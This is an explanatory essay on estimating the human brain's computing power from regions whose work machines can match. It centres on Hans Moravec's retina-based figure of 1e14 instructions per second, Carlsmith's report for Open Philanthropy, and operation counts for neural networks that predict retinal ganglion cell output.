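# Estimating the brain's computing power from regions whose work machines can match

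## What a functional estimate of brain compute is

The functional method estimates how much computing power, or compute, would be enough to do what a human brain does. People who use it pick a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, work out how much compute the machine needs, and scale that figure up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the 1980s with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. The inventor and technology writer Ray Kurzweil did it in 2005 with hearing and the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for its role in controlling movement. Since then, people have tried the method with programs that label photographs, transcribe speech and translate between languages.

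The fullest treatment of the method is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. The name "functional method" comes from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose arguments prompted the report. Carlsmith's functional estimates run from about 1e12 to 1e20 arithmetic operations per second (1e12 is a one followed by twelve zeros). The highest is a hundred million times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from which model of the retina he uses and what he compares when scaling up.

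### Why forecasters wanted the number

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to forecast when machines would match human intelligence. Computers were getting steadily faster for the same money, so an estimate of the brain's computing power let them project when computers would reach it. Both men knew that machines would also need the right software, which could be very hard to create. Moravec argued that computer power set the pace of AI at the time, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software.

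Open Philanthropy wanted the number for a different calculation. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was studying when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI systems, and she used the brain figure as an input because the compute needed to run a system is related to the compute needed to train it. Training uses compute and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so estimating what training requires at least begins to account for the difficulty of producing that software, which the older forecasts left out.

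### Units, cells and networks

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed per second. In 2020, a V100, a chip commonly used for AI, cost about $10,000 and could do around 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, cost about $1 billion and could do about 4e17 FLOP/s.

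Moravec measured computing power in an older unit, MIPS, or million instructions per second. His estimate for the whole brain, 100 million MIPS, is 1e14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, because it can be something other than arithmetic, such as fetching a number from memory. Carlsmith still counts one of Moravec's calculations as roughly one FLOP, and the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

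A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. The human brain has roughly 1e11 of them. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. The brain has perhaps 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience.

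An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on this arrangement. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its job well. A forward pass is one run of a trained network on one input, such as a photograph. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so anyone who knows the network's design can count the FLOPs, which makes these networks convenient for the functional method.

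### The calculation

Published estimates rarely set out every step, but they all fit one form:

Whole-brain compute = (operations per run × runs per second × human-level factor ÷ task share) × scaling factor

Operations per run is the compute the machine uses to do the job once, such as labelling one photograph. Runs per second is how often the brain does the same job. People can recognise about ten images a second, so Carlsmith supposes that an image-labelling network runs ten times a second. These two terms are the easiest to estimate.

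The human-level factor adjusts for the machine doing the job worse than a person. If a program would need ten times the compute to match people, the factor is 10. The factor is usually a guess, because nobody has built the better program.

The task share is the fraction of the region's capacity that goes to the matched task, the one that both the machine and the region are supposed to do. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate for the whole region is the machine's compute divided by a tenth, or ten times as much. Moravec in effect set the share to 1, because he took detecting edges and motion to be the retina's whole job. For a region that does many things at once, it is not clear that the fraction means anything. Carlsmith suggests using the share of the region's spikes or signalling energy that goes to the task as a loose guide. He also offers a comparison that counts against the whole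 idea, asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a millionth may not be a safe lower bound, because there may be no true fraction.

The scaling factor is how many times larger the whole brain is than the region. Size can be measured by volume, mass, neuron count, synapse count or energy use, and these measures give different factors.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a brain region sorts sounds into types ten times a second, and that a program can sort one sound with 1e8 FLOPs. The program needs 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with the region. It makes more mistakes than people do, and a program with ten times the compute would not, so the estimate rises to 1e10 FLOP/s. Sorting sounds uses a tenth of the region's capacity, so doing all of the region's work would take 1e11 FLOP/s. The region is a hundredth of the brain by volume, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1e13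 FLOP/s.

Now suppose a sceptic accepts the program's FLOP count but thinks that the program would need a hundred times the compute to match people, that sorting uses only a hundredth of the region's capacity, and that the result should be scaled up by neuron count, with the region holding a thousandth of the brain's neurons. The sceptic's estimate is 1e16, a thousand times larger than the previous one, even though both use the same measurements of the machine.

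Dividing by the task share also assumes that the rest of the region's work needs about as much compute per unit of capacity as the matched task does. Multiplying by the scaling factor extends this assumption to the rest of the brain.

The main alternative is the mechanistic method, which involves counting neurons, synapses and spikes and assigning a number of operations to each. Carlsmith's estimate by this method is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The functional method requires no theory of what a neuron or synapse computes, but it does require knowing what a region does. Neuroscientists mostly lack that knowledge outside early sensory processing and motor control, which partly explains why so many of the cases come from those areas.

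### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith defines what a brain does as performing cognitive tasks, and he defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. It doesn't matter how the machine gets from input to output or whether it is conscious.

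In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, made a related distinction between the compute for a model that performs the brain's tasks and the compute for capturing everything a brain does, including keeping itself alive. A similar difference in aim helps explain why published estimates vary so widely. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, includes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates of the compute needed to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its workings at some level of detail. Their figures are 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible. The same page gives Eric Drexler's estimate from comparisons of tasks, which is under 1e15 FLOP/s. These estimates don't contradict each other, since Drexler estimated the compute for similar performance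 and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute for a copy.

Even for performance alone, showing that some amount of compute is enough doesn't show that it is required. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a program that labels a photograph with 1e9 FLOPs shows that 1e9 is enough to label it to that standard, but a later program may need fewer. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a good estimate for the brain would also be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

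Carlsmith avoids talking about the compute "equivalent" to a brain because he thinks the phrase is undefined until somebody explains what the comparison is for, as the number of bricks "equivalent" to a steel bridge would be. In his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he asks only that the figures be "big enough, in principle".

Functional estimates establish even this only in part. If a machine performs a task, its compute is enough for that task. For everything else the brain does, the estimate rests only on the assumption that compute scales with size. If planning a journey takes much more compute per neuron than detecting an edge, an estimate from edge detection will be too low. If a program could detect edges with much less compute than the machine uses, the estimate will be too high. Both errors could affect the same estimate, and I know of no general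 reason for them to cancel.

The claim also holds only with the right software. In 2020, Fugaku was already faster than the top of the mechanistic range that Carlsmith found plausible, but nobody knew what program would make it do the work of a person.

### Memory, communication and training

A computer needs memory to hold its numbers and enough bandwidth to move them to where the arithmetic happens, or its processors sit idle. Carlsmith assumes an adequate supply of both, though he acknowledges that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The V100 chip's 1e14 FLOP/s falls within many estimates for the whole brain, but if each synapse takes about a byte to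 store, the brain's synapses would fill the memory of something like 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips.

Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, a network that labels photographs, uses about 1e10 FLOPs on each photograph. Training it took about 1e19, a billion times as much. A computer that sustained 1e14 FLOP/s would label a photograph in a ten-thousandth of a second but would need more than a day to train the network. Functional estimates count only the computation needed to run a system, so a computer that exactly matched such an estimate might be able to run a brain-like system and still be far too slow to train it.

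Running and training are less distinct in brains than in artificial networks. A typical image-labelling network keeps its weights fixed after training, whereas neurons in the visual parts of the brain go on learning. An estimate based on the compute needed to run such a network therefore leaves out whatever compute it would take to keep learning during use. Some tasks people do, such as spending a week on an unfamiliar problem, plausibly depend on such learning.

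## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec worked for decades on robots that navigate by sight, first at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University. He knew roughly how many instructions a computer needs to find an edge or a movement in a video image. The human retina does something similar, so he used it as the starting point for his estimate of the brain's computing power.

### What the retina does

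Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from his book *Robot*, estimated that the retina has about 1e8 neurons, of five kinds. Photoreceptors respond to light and send signals to bipolar cells, which each cover a small area, and to horizontal cells, which cover a wider one. Amacrine cells link the bipolar cells to one another, and ganglion cells collect the results. The fibres of about a million ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which runs to regions deep in the brain.

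The optic nerve has too few fibres to carry a separate signal from every photoreceptor to the brain. Each ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the image. In a typical cell, light at the centre of the patch and light in the ring around it have opposite effects, so uniform light changes the cell's firing only a little, while a boundary between light and dark changes it a lot. Other cells respond mainly when the brightness of their patch changes, as it does when something moves across it. Moravec summed this up as a million edge and motion detections, repeated about ten times a second.

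The retina suits the functional method better than most parts of the brain. Markus Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, gave the reasons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019). An experimenter controls what falls on the retina and knows that its output matters, because all the brain's visual input comes from there. The signals also travel almost entirely in one direction. By contrast, someone who records spikes in the hippocampus, deep inside the brain, doesn't know which features of those spikes matter to the region's work.

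### The calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the steps. A robot-vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina has a million patches and handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes:

1e6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the human brain, at about 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second.

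In the general formula, one run is a million detections and takes 1e8 instructions. The human-level factor and the task share are both 1, and the scaling factor is 1e5.

The rate of ten images a second is the least certain of the three numbers that describe the retina. According to Carlsmith, Moravec chose it because people can't tell separate frames apart at higher rates, but he also conceded that people notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 images a second raises the whole-brain estimate to 5e14. Meister put the retina's immediate response at around ten milliseconds, which would justify 100 images a second and an estimate of 1e15.

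Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 1e11 neurons. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His estimate instead relies on efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. He had an example of such a program for the retina, but assumed that one could exist for nearly all of the rest of the brain.

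### Where the hundred instructions came from

Moravec took the figure of 100 operations from robot vision, where programmers had been detecting edges and motion in video for years, rather than from studies of neurons. An example, which isn't his, shows why the figure is reasonable. Suppose a program looks for an edge by comparing the middle of a 7-by-7-pixel grid with the pixels around it. It multiplies each of the 49 brightness values by a weight and adds the products, which takes 49 multiplications and 48 additions, or 97 operations. A smaller grid would take fewer operations, and a program that also compared successive frames would take more.

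The computers available to robot builders through the 1970s and 1980s ran at about 1 MIPS, so those programs had to be efficient. Moravec wrote that the best results at that speed came from "finely hand-crafted programs" that wasted as little as possible. His figure is therefore based on efficient code written by specialists.

Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, thought Moravec's figures for the computing power needed for robot vision were likely accurate, given Moravec's expertise (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, 2019). He didn't offer a measurement of his own. He was also endorsing only the first step of Moravec's estimate, and for the whole brain he favoured a count based on spikes passing through synapses.

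The robot's detections may also differ from the retina's. Moravec called the computer-vision steps "roughly equivalent" to the retina's known function, but he compared descriptions of what each does and did not check that the program's output matched the signals in an optic nerve.

### From 1e12 to 1e14

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold over about 25 years. He gave its history in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, without using the retina, and got about 1e12 operations per second. His late-1970s essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of a million. This fits the same figure, since computers then did about 1e6 operations per second.

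Moravec turned to the retina in the mid-1980s, while writing *Mind Children* (1988). Later versions of his estimate all keep the retina at about 1e9 operations per second and differ mainly in how they scale that figure up to the whole brain.

| Year | Instructions per detection | Retina, per second | Step from retina to brain | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | 1e9 | neuron count, about 10,000 times | 1e13 |
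| 1998 | 100 | 1e9 | volume, about 100,000 times | 1e14 |
| 2000 | "a few hundred" | over 1e9 | weight, about 75,000 times | almost 1e14 |
| 2008 | 100 | 1e9 | weight, 75,000 times, rounded up to 100,000 | 1e14 |

Moravec's estimate rose from 1e13 to 1e14 entirely because he changed the last step, scaling from the retina to the brain by volume instead of neuron count. His reason was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. People still dispute this choice. Carlsmith dates the volume comparison to 1988, but the sentence he quotes is in the 1998 article. The 1988 figure also appears in Moravec's later essay *The Universal Robot*, where he equated the retina with one Cray 2, then among the world's fastest supercomputers, and the brain with ten thousand.

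The 1988 step is harder to reconstruct. Ten years later, Moravec used round numbers of 1e8 neurons in the retina and 1e11 in the brain. Their ratio is 1,000, which would give 1e12, but his 1988 estimate of 1e13 requires a ratio of 10,000. He could have reached that ratio by counting only some of the retina's cells, since most of the 1e8 are photoreceptors, or by using a higher count for the brain, since textbooks of the time allowed up to 1e12 neurons.

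In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) raised his estimate for a well-coded detection to "a few hundred" instructions, and put the retina's ten million detections a second at "over 1,000 MIPS". If "a few hundred" means 300, the retina needs 3,000 MIPS. He still allowed only 50,000 MIPS for each gram of brain tissue, which is 1,000 MIPS divided by 0.02 grams, the weight he gave elsewhere for the retina. For a brain of 1,500 grams that comes to 75 million MIPS, which he described as "almost 100 million". Using 3,000 MIPS for the retina would have given 225 million. He called the step to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

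Moravec's description of the retina's size also changed. In 1998 he described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. In 2000 he counted only a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which held the edge and motion circuitry without the light detectors. The first description allows a volume of up to 0.05 cubic centimetres and a ratio of about 30,000, and the second gives about 0.03 cubic centimetres and a ratio of about 50,000. Both ratios are lower than 100,000. This discrepancy is small beside the others, and rounding can hide it, but it means that even one significant digit overstates the precision of Moravec's figure.

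The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), a year after *Mind Children*. He assumed that a ganglion cell compares centre and surround about 100 times a second, using about 100 additions each time. For a million fibres that makes 1e10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the retina. He then scaled this up by neuron count. The textbook he used put the number of neurons in the brain at 1e10 to 1e12, so his estimate for the brain was 1e12 to 1e14 additions per second.

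Merkle described his range as in good agreement with Moravec's 1988 figure, which falls in the middle of it. The range was so wide that almost any retina-based estimate of the time would have agreed with it. Merkle's estimate wasn't independent of Moravec's either, because he cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for answering questions. Multiplying Merkle's retina figure by Moravec's later factor of 100,000 would give 1e15 for the brain. The two men assumed that a single detection takes about the same amount of computation, and differed mainly over how often the retina makes one.

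### What the calculation leaves out

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith lists several other functions, drawing mostly on a 2010 review by Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister, and isn't sure how many of them neuroscientists knew about when Moravec made his estimate.

Experiments show that the retina anticipates motion, which makes up for the time photoreceptors take to turn light into a signal. Without this correction, the wave of activity that a moving object sets off in the ganglion cells would lag behind the object's image. In the mouse, a network of electrically connected ganglion cells registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever its speed. A program that only flags motion in each patch doesn't correct for the delay.

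Retinal cells also settle into the rhythm of a regularly flashing light, and some of them respond when a flash is missing. A program would have to keep some record of the recent past to reproduce this, and the 100-instruction detection doesn't obviously include one.

A third omission is adaptation to light. Over a day the level of light varies by about nine orders of magnitude (a factor of a billion), but a neuron's firing can cover only about two (a factor of a hundred), so the retina has to adjust its sensitivity continually. When a person reads or looks around, the eyes make frequent jumps called saccades, each of which sweeps the image across the retina for tens of milliseconds. The retina can suppress vision during these jumps.

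Adaptation is the only one of these functions for which there is any indication of the compute needed. Meister reported that a model with three changing variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and he expected adaptation to add little to the compute needed for the main flow of signals through the retina. Carlsmith gives no figure for the other functions. These functions all use the same million output fibres, so they would raise the number of instructions per output but not the number of outputs. If the full job took 1,000 instructions per output instead of 100, Moravec's estimate for the brain would rise to 1e15 instructions per second.

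Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, and some may do more complicated work than others. Gollisch and Meister argued from the variety of the retina's cells that the retina may have functions not yet discovered.

Moravec gave little argument for his next assumption, that the rest of the brain works about as hard as the retina. In his Edge essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that most of the brain was still a mystery but wrote that its neurons seemed to work "about as diligently" as those in the visual system. Meister's view gives the assumption some support. He saw nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known chemical messenger. He was also sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit for the brain, but he meant scaling up a model of the whole retina. Moravec's 1e9 covers only some of the retina's work,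 so scaling it up can't give an upper limit.

Besides checks against a chess computer and the brain's memory, Moravec used his conversion to rank robots against animals. By his numbers, Navlab, a self-driving vehicle from Carnegie Mellon that ran on about 100 MIPS, had the mental power of a housefly with 100,000 neurons. A robot with 1,000 MIPS was on a par with a guppy, and the Stanford Cart, which around 1980 took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course, performed like a slug. These rankings would support the conversion if someone had given the robots and the animals the same task, but nobody had.

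### The hardware forecast

Moravec changed his predicted date for a fast enough computer as his figures changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and reach 1e12 operations per second. By the end of the decade he saw that no such programme was coming, and he predicted that a supercomputer would be fast enough in about 20 years.

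In the mid-1980s Moravec stopped counting on special efforts and began extrapolating the price of ordinary computers. In *Mind Children* he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 1e13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform 1e14 by about 2030. The second prediction required a hundred times as much compute per dollar, but the date hardly changed because the cost of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

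Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 2000 he estimated that personal computers needed to be a million times more powerful to match a human brain, which is about 20 doublings. That would take 20 years at the fastest rate, 30 at the middle one and 40 at the slowest. His forecast of "two or three decades" therefore assumed that capacity would keep doubling at least as fast as in the 1980s. His 1998 article described the expected machines as "cheap machines in the 2020s" and also as home computers before 2030.

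Computers reached the speed roughly when Moravec had forecast. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 1e13 operations per second, enough to match a brain by his 1988 estimate. By 2020 the V100 chip offered ten times the speed he had forecast in *Mind Children* for the same price. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has a peak speed of about 1e14 FLOP/s. It went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, though shops often charged well over that. The RTX 5080, listed at $999, has a little over half that speed.

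A home computer with the faster card therefore met the looser form of the forecast five years before the deadline. The stricter form, 1e14 for $1,000, was about one doubling away in 2025, or slightly more counting the price of the rest of the computer. These are peak speeds, which a graphics card approaches only when it does the same simple arithmetic on a great many numbers at once. The retinal calculation suits such a chip because it consists of a million small identical sums, but it is much less clear whether the rest of the brain's work would.

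Moravec's forecast covered memory as well as speed, and memory has fallen far short of it. By his rule of one megabyte for each MIPS, a machine of 100 million MIPS should have 1e14 bytes of memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that.

The forecast was right about the price of arithmetic, but its success doesn't bear on whether 1e14 FLOP/s is the right estimate for the brain. Graphics cards would have reached 1e14 FLOP/s in the same year even if the brain's work took 1e17.

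### The claim about human-level machines

Moravec gave a separate date for machines that could do what people do, and it changed much more than his hardware date. According to the Social Science Research Council's page on *Mind Children*, he expected human equivalence within forty years, so by about 2028. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", so by about 2048, which is about twenty years after his date for cheap hardware.

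Moravec's main argument that machine ability follows computing power was historical. From 1960 to 1990 computers grew far more powerful for the money, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. Early on, a few laboratories had the largest computers in the world. Later, many groups shared smaller budgets and bought cheaper machines of about the same speed. Progress in AI over those decades was disappointing. After 1990 the power available to each program began to double every year, and programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vehicles started to work. Pearlmutter also found it striking that AI's slow years coincided with flat computing power per researcher, and thought this suggested that computing power may have been the main factor.

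The opposite view was common in the AI laboratories where Moravec trained. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought that arithmetic had misled people like McCarthy. The first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks, which made them seem far more powerful than a brain, but only because people are so bad at arithmetic. Vision was much harder for computers. On a 1 MIPS machine, a single image filled the memory, and a serious analysis of it took hours.

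The historical argument shows that too little computing power can hold a field back, and the later record supports Moravec against McCarthy on this. The argument doesn't show how much would be enough, since the programs of the 1990s succeeded with a tiny fraction of 1e14. Moravec expected factories to train robot programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots and then copy the results, rather than have the home computer produce its own software.

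## Neural networks that predict the retina's output

Moravec used a loose task, finding edges and motion, to compare the retina with machines. Neuroscientists have since built models for a stricter task, predicting the spikes that individual ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, send in response to natural scenes. In a typical experiment, researchers remove an animal's retina, keep it alive in a dish, project images onto it and record from some of its ganglion cells. A model then receives the same images and has to predict each recorded cell's firing from moment to moment.

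Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) reports a standard of success that Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist whose laboratory builds such models, expected his field to accept. A model would have to predict each cell's responses as closely as those responses match one another on repeated trials, and reproduce the correlations between cells. Such a model would, almost by definition, capture everything the retina communicates to the brain. Its task share in the general formula would be 1, a value Moravec had to assume.

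### How researchers score a model

A ganglion cell's response varies from one showing of a clip to the next. Some groups therefore show the clip several times, average the responses, and check how well the average from one set of showings correlates with the average from another. This correlation, called the cell's reliability, serves as a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy, because no model can predict noise. Other groups report how much of the explainable variance (the variance in the response that depends on the stimulus) their model predicts.

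Both scores treat all errors alike. Baccus gave the example of a tiger hiding in the bushes. A model that missed the tiger might lose very little correlation, though the error would matter a great deal to the animal whose retina it predicts.

The retina's responses to natural scenes are harder to model than its responses to the spots, flashes and moving bars that laboratories traditionally used. The classic model of a ganglion cell is in effect a single artificial unit that takes pixels as inputs and sets negative totals to zero. It does well with simple stimuli, such as a uniform flicker, but badly with natural scenes. Virgili and Marre (2025) conclude in their review, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, that two layers of such units can often capture responses to still photographs, but that natural films seem to need at least three.

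### A salamander retina in three layers

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on recordings from salamander retinas (*The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes*, 2019). A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The group published a journal version, *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, in 2023.

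The salamander retinas were shown 50 minutes of natural photographs. A new photograph appeared every second and jittered 30 times a second, to imitate the small movements an eye makes while fixating. The network's input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over the previous 400 milliseconds, in 40 steps of 10 milliseconds. Its first two layers each contain eight types of unit, and every type covers the whole patch. In the third layer, each model ganglion cell takes a weighted sum of all the second layer's outputs.

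Carlsmith reports a correlation above 0.7 between the network's predictions and the cells' responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the responses themselves. This fits Baccus's estimate that the model reaches 85 to 90% of the retina's correlation with itself. That 0.8 ceiling is probably too low, because the researchers tested each network on only 5 to 10 showings of the same clip, and they acknowledge that the ceiling would rise with more.

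Although it was trained only on jittered photographs, the network also reproduced several abilities that Moravec's calculation leaves out. Its model ganglion cells anticipated the position of a steadily moving bar, and they responded to a missing flash at about the right time over a range of flash rates. This network could not tell an object's motion from the motion of the whole scene, but networks trained on films of swimming fish could. The network receives only the past 400 milliseconds of input, so it cannot reproduce longer-lasting effects such as slow adaptation to contrast. The results suggest that a network of this size can do much of what Moravec omitted without any extra arithmetic.

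### The cost of one cell and of many

Baccus gave Open Philanthropy the network's operation count. Each unit in the first layer multiplies 15 × 15 pixels at 40 time steps by a weight, which makes 9,000 multiplications and about as many additions. One more operation applies the threshold. The layer has 36 × 36 positions and eight types of unit, or 10,368 units. The counts for each 10-millisecond step are:

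- First layer: 18,001 FLOPs × 10,368 units = 1.87e8
- Second layer: 1,937 FLOPs × 5,408 units = 1.05e7
- Third layer: 10,816 FLOPs for each ganglion cell

The total for one ganglion cell is about 1.97e8 FLOPs per step. At 100 steps per second, predicting one second of the cell's output takes about 2e10 FLOPs.

The first layer accounts for about 95% of this, and all the ganglion cells that the network models can share it. Each additional cell adds only the third layer's 10,816 FLOPs per step, or about 1e6 FLOP/s. The FLOP/s per cell therefore depend almost entirely on how many cells share the network. The last column of the table below multiplies the FLOP/s per cell by the million ganglion cells in a human retina.

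| Cells sharing the network | Network, FLOP/s | Per cell, FLOP/s | Whole retina, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0e10 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 | 2.0e10 | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 2.04e10 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 2.24e10 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

A typical recording covers about ten cells. Baccus could easily imagine scaling up to 676 cells, one for each position in the second layer, or to 2,500, one for each input pixel. Carlsmith used 2,500, which gave about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell and 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole retina, but he said he had no clear idea how to choose the number of cells.

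The layer counts allow a rough check on Carlsmith's choice of 1e13 FLOP/s. If the same design covered a whole retina, the first two layers would need about 1.6e7 FLOP/s for each position in the image, and each ganglion cell would add about 1e6. With one position for each of the million ganglion cells, the total is 1.7e13 FLOP/s. With one for each of the 5 million cones, the receptors that work in bright light, it is about 8e13. Carlsmith's figure is therefore a little low for this design but roughly the right size. The figure of 2e15 from a typical recording is far too high, because it assumes a separate network for every ten cells.

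### A recurrent network for primate cells

Eleanor Batty, Josh Merel and colleagues modeled the retina of a species much closer to humans in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (2017). They used a recurrent network, which feeds its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next time step. This lets it carry a memory of the recent past, so it needs only the current image at each step, whereas the salamander network reprocesses the last 400 milliseconds every time.

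Batty's network has two layers of 50 units and takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels. It predicted the responses of two types of ganglion cell to a film it had not been trained on, and did so better than older, simpler models. Carlsmith reports that it captured about 80% of explainable variance across experiments and cell types. Markus Meister, a Caltech biologist, told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that current models could explain something like 80% of the variance in the retina's response to natural scenes. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the salamander network's correlation of 0.7 against 0.8. Explained variance goes with the square of the correlation, so the salamander network's shortfall is larger when measured as variance.

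One step of the recurrent network takes a little over 50,000 multiplications and as many additions, or about 1e5 FLOPs. Each step covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network runs about 1,200 steps a second and uses a little over 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how the computation would grow with the number of cells, so he assumed a separate network for each ganglion cell. For the retina's million ganglion cells, that comes to 1e14 FLOP/s. But several cells shared each of Batty's networks, and if ten cells could share one on average, the total would fall to 1e13 FLOP/s.

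### Why the figures are so far above Moravec's

Carlsmith's two totals for the retina are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's 1e9, and they lead to whole-brain estimates of 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. The size of the difference surprised Carlsmith. If Moravec was right about the computation needed to detect edges and motion, the functions he left out would have to multiply the total by 10,000 or more to explain the gap.

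Part of the gap comes from the networks' shorter time steps. Moravec assumed ten detections a second for each ganglion cell, while the salamander network runs at 100 steps a second and the primate network at about 1,200. The rest comes from the computation in each step. If 2,500 cells share the salamander network and each primate cell has its own, both networks use about 1e5 FLOPs per cell in each step, a thousand times the 100 instructions Moravec allowed per detection.

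A step of 10 milliseconds is easy to justify because it roughly matches the speed of the retina's immediate response. I see no comparable reason to assume the brain needs 1,200 steps a second. At 100 steps a second, the primate network would also need about 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole retina, if a network of the same size still worked. The thousandfold difference in computation per step would remain.

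Some of this difference arises because the networks have a harder task, which includes keeping track of the recent past. Matching every spike may also take more computation than a machine with human-level sight would need, if the brain tolerates small errors in its input. E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who is developing an artificial retina, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) that nobody knows whether a given inaccuracy matters or whether a person would notice it.

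The networks also appear to do more arithmetic than necessary, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had no reason to minimise. They did limit the model's size in one respect, testing different numbers of unit types and choosing eight, the smallest number that gave nearly the best accuracy. But their photographs moved only 30 times a second while the network ran 100 steps a second, so the first layer filtered the same picture about three times in a row.

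A program could use fewer multiplications by filtering each image once, storing the result and then combining the 40 stored values. If a unit's weights can be separated into a pattern in space and a pattern in time, this takes 225 + 40 = 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. The centre and surround of a cell's patch respond with different timing, so a unit might need two such filters, or 530 multiplications. For the whole-retina version of the network, the total would fall from 1.7e13 to about 3.5e12 FLOP/s, and the second and third layers would then account for most of the computation. Only an experiment could show whether the predictions would stay as accurate.

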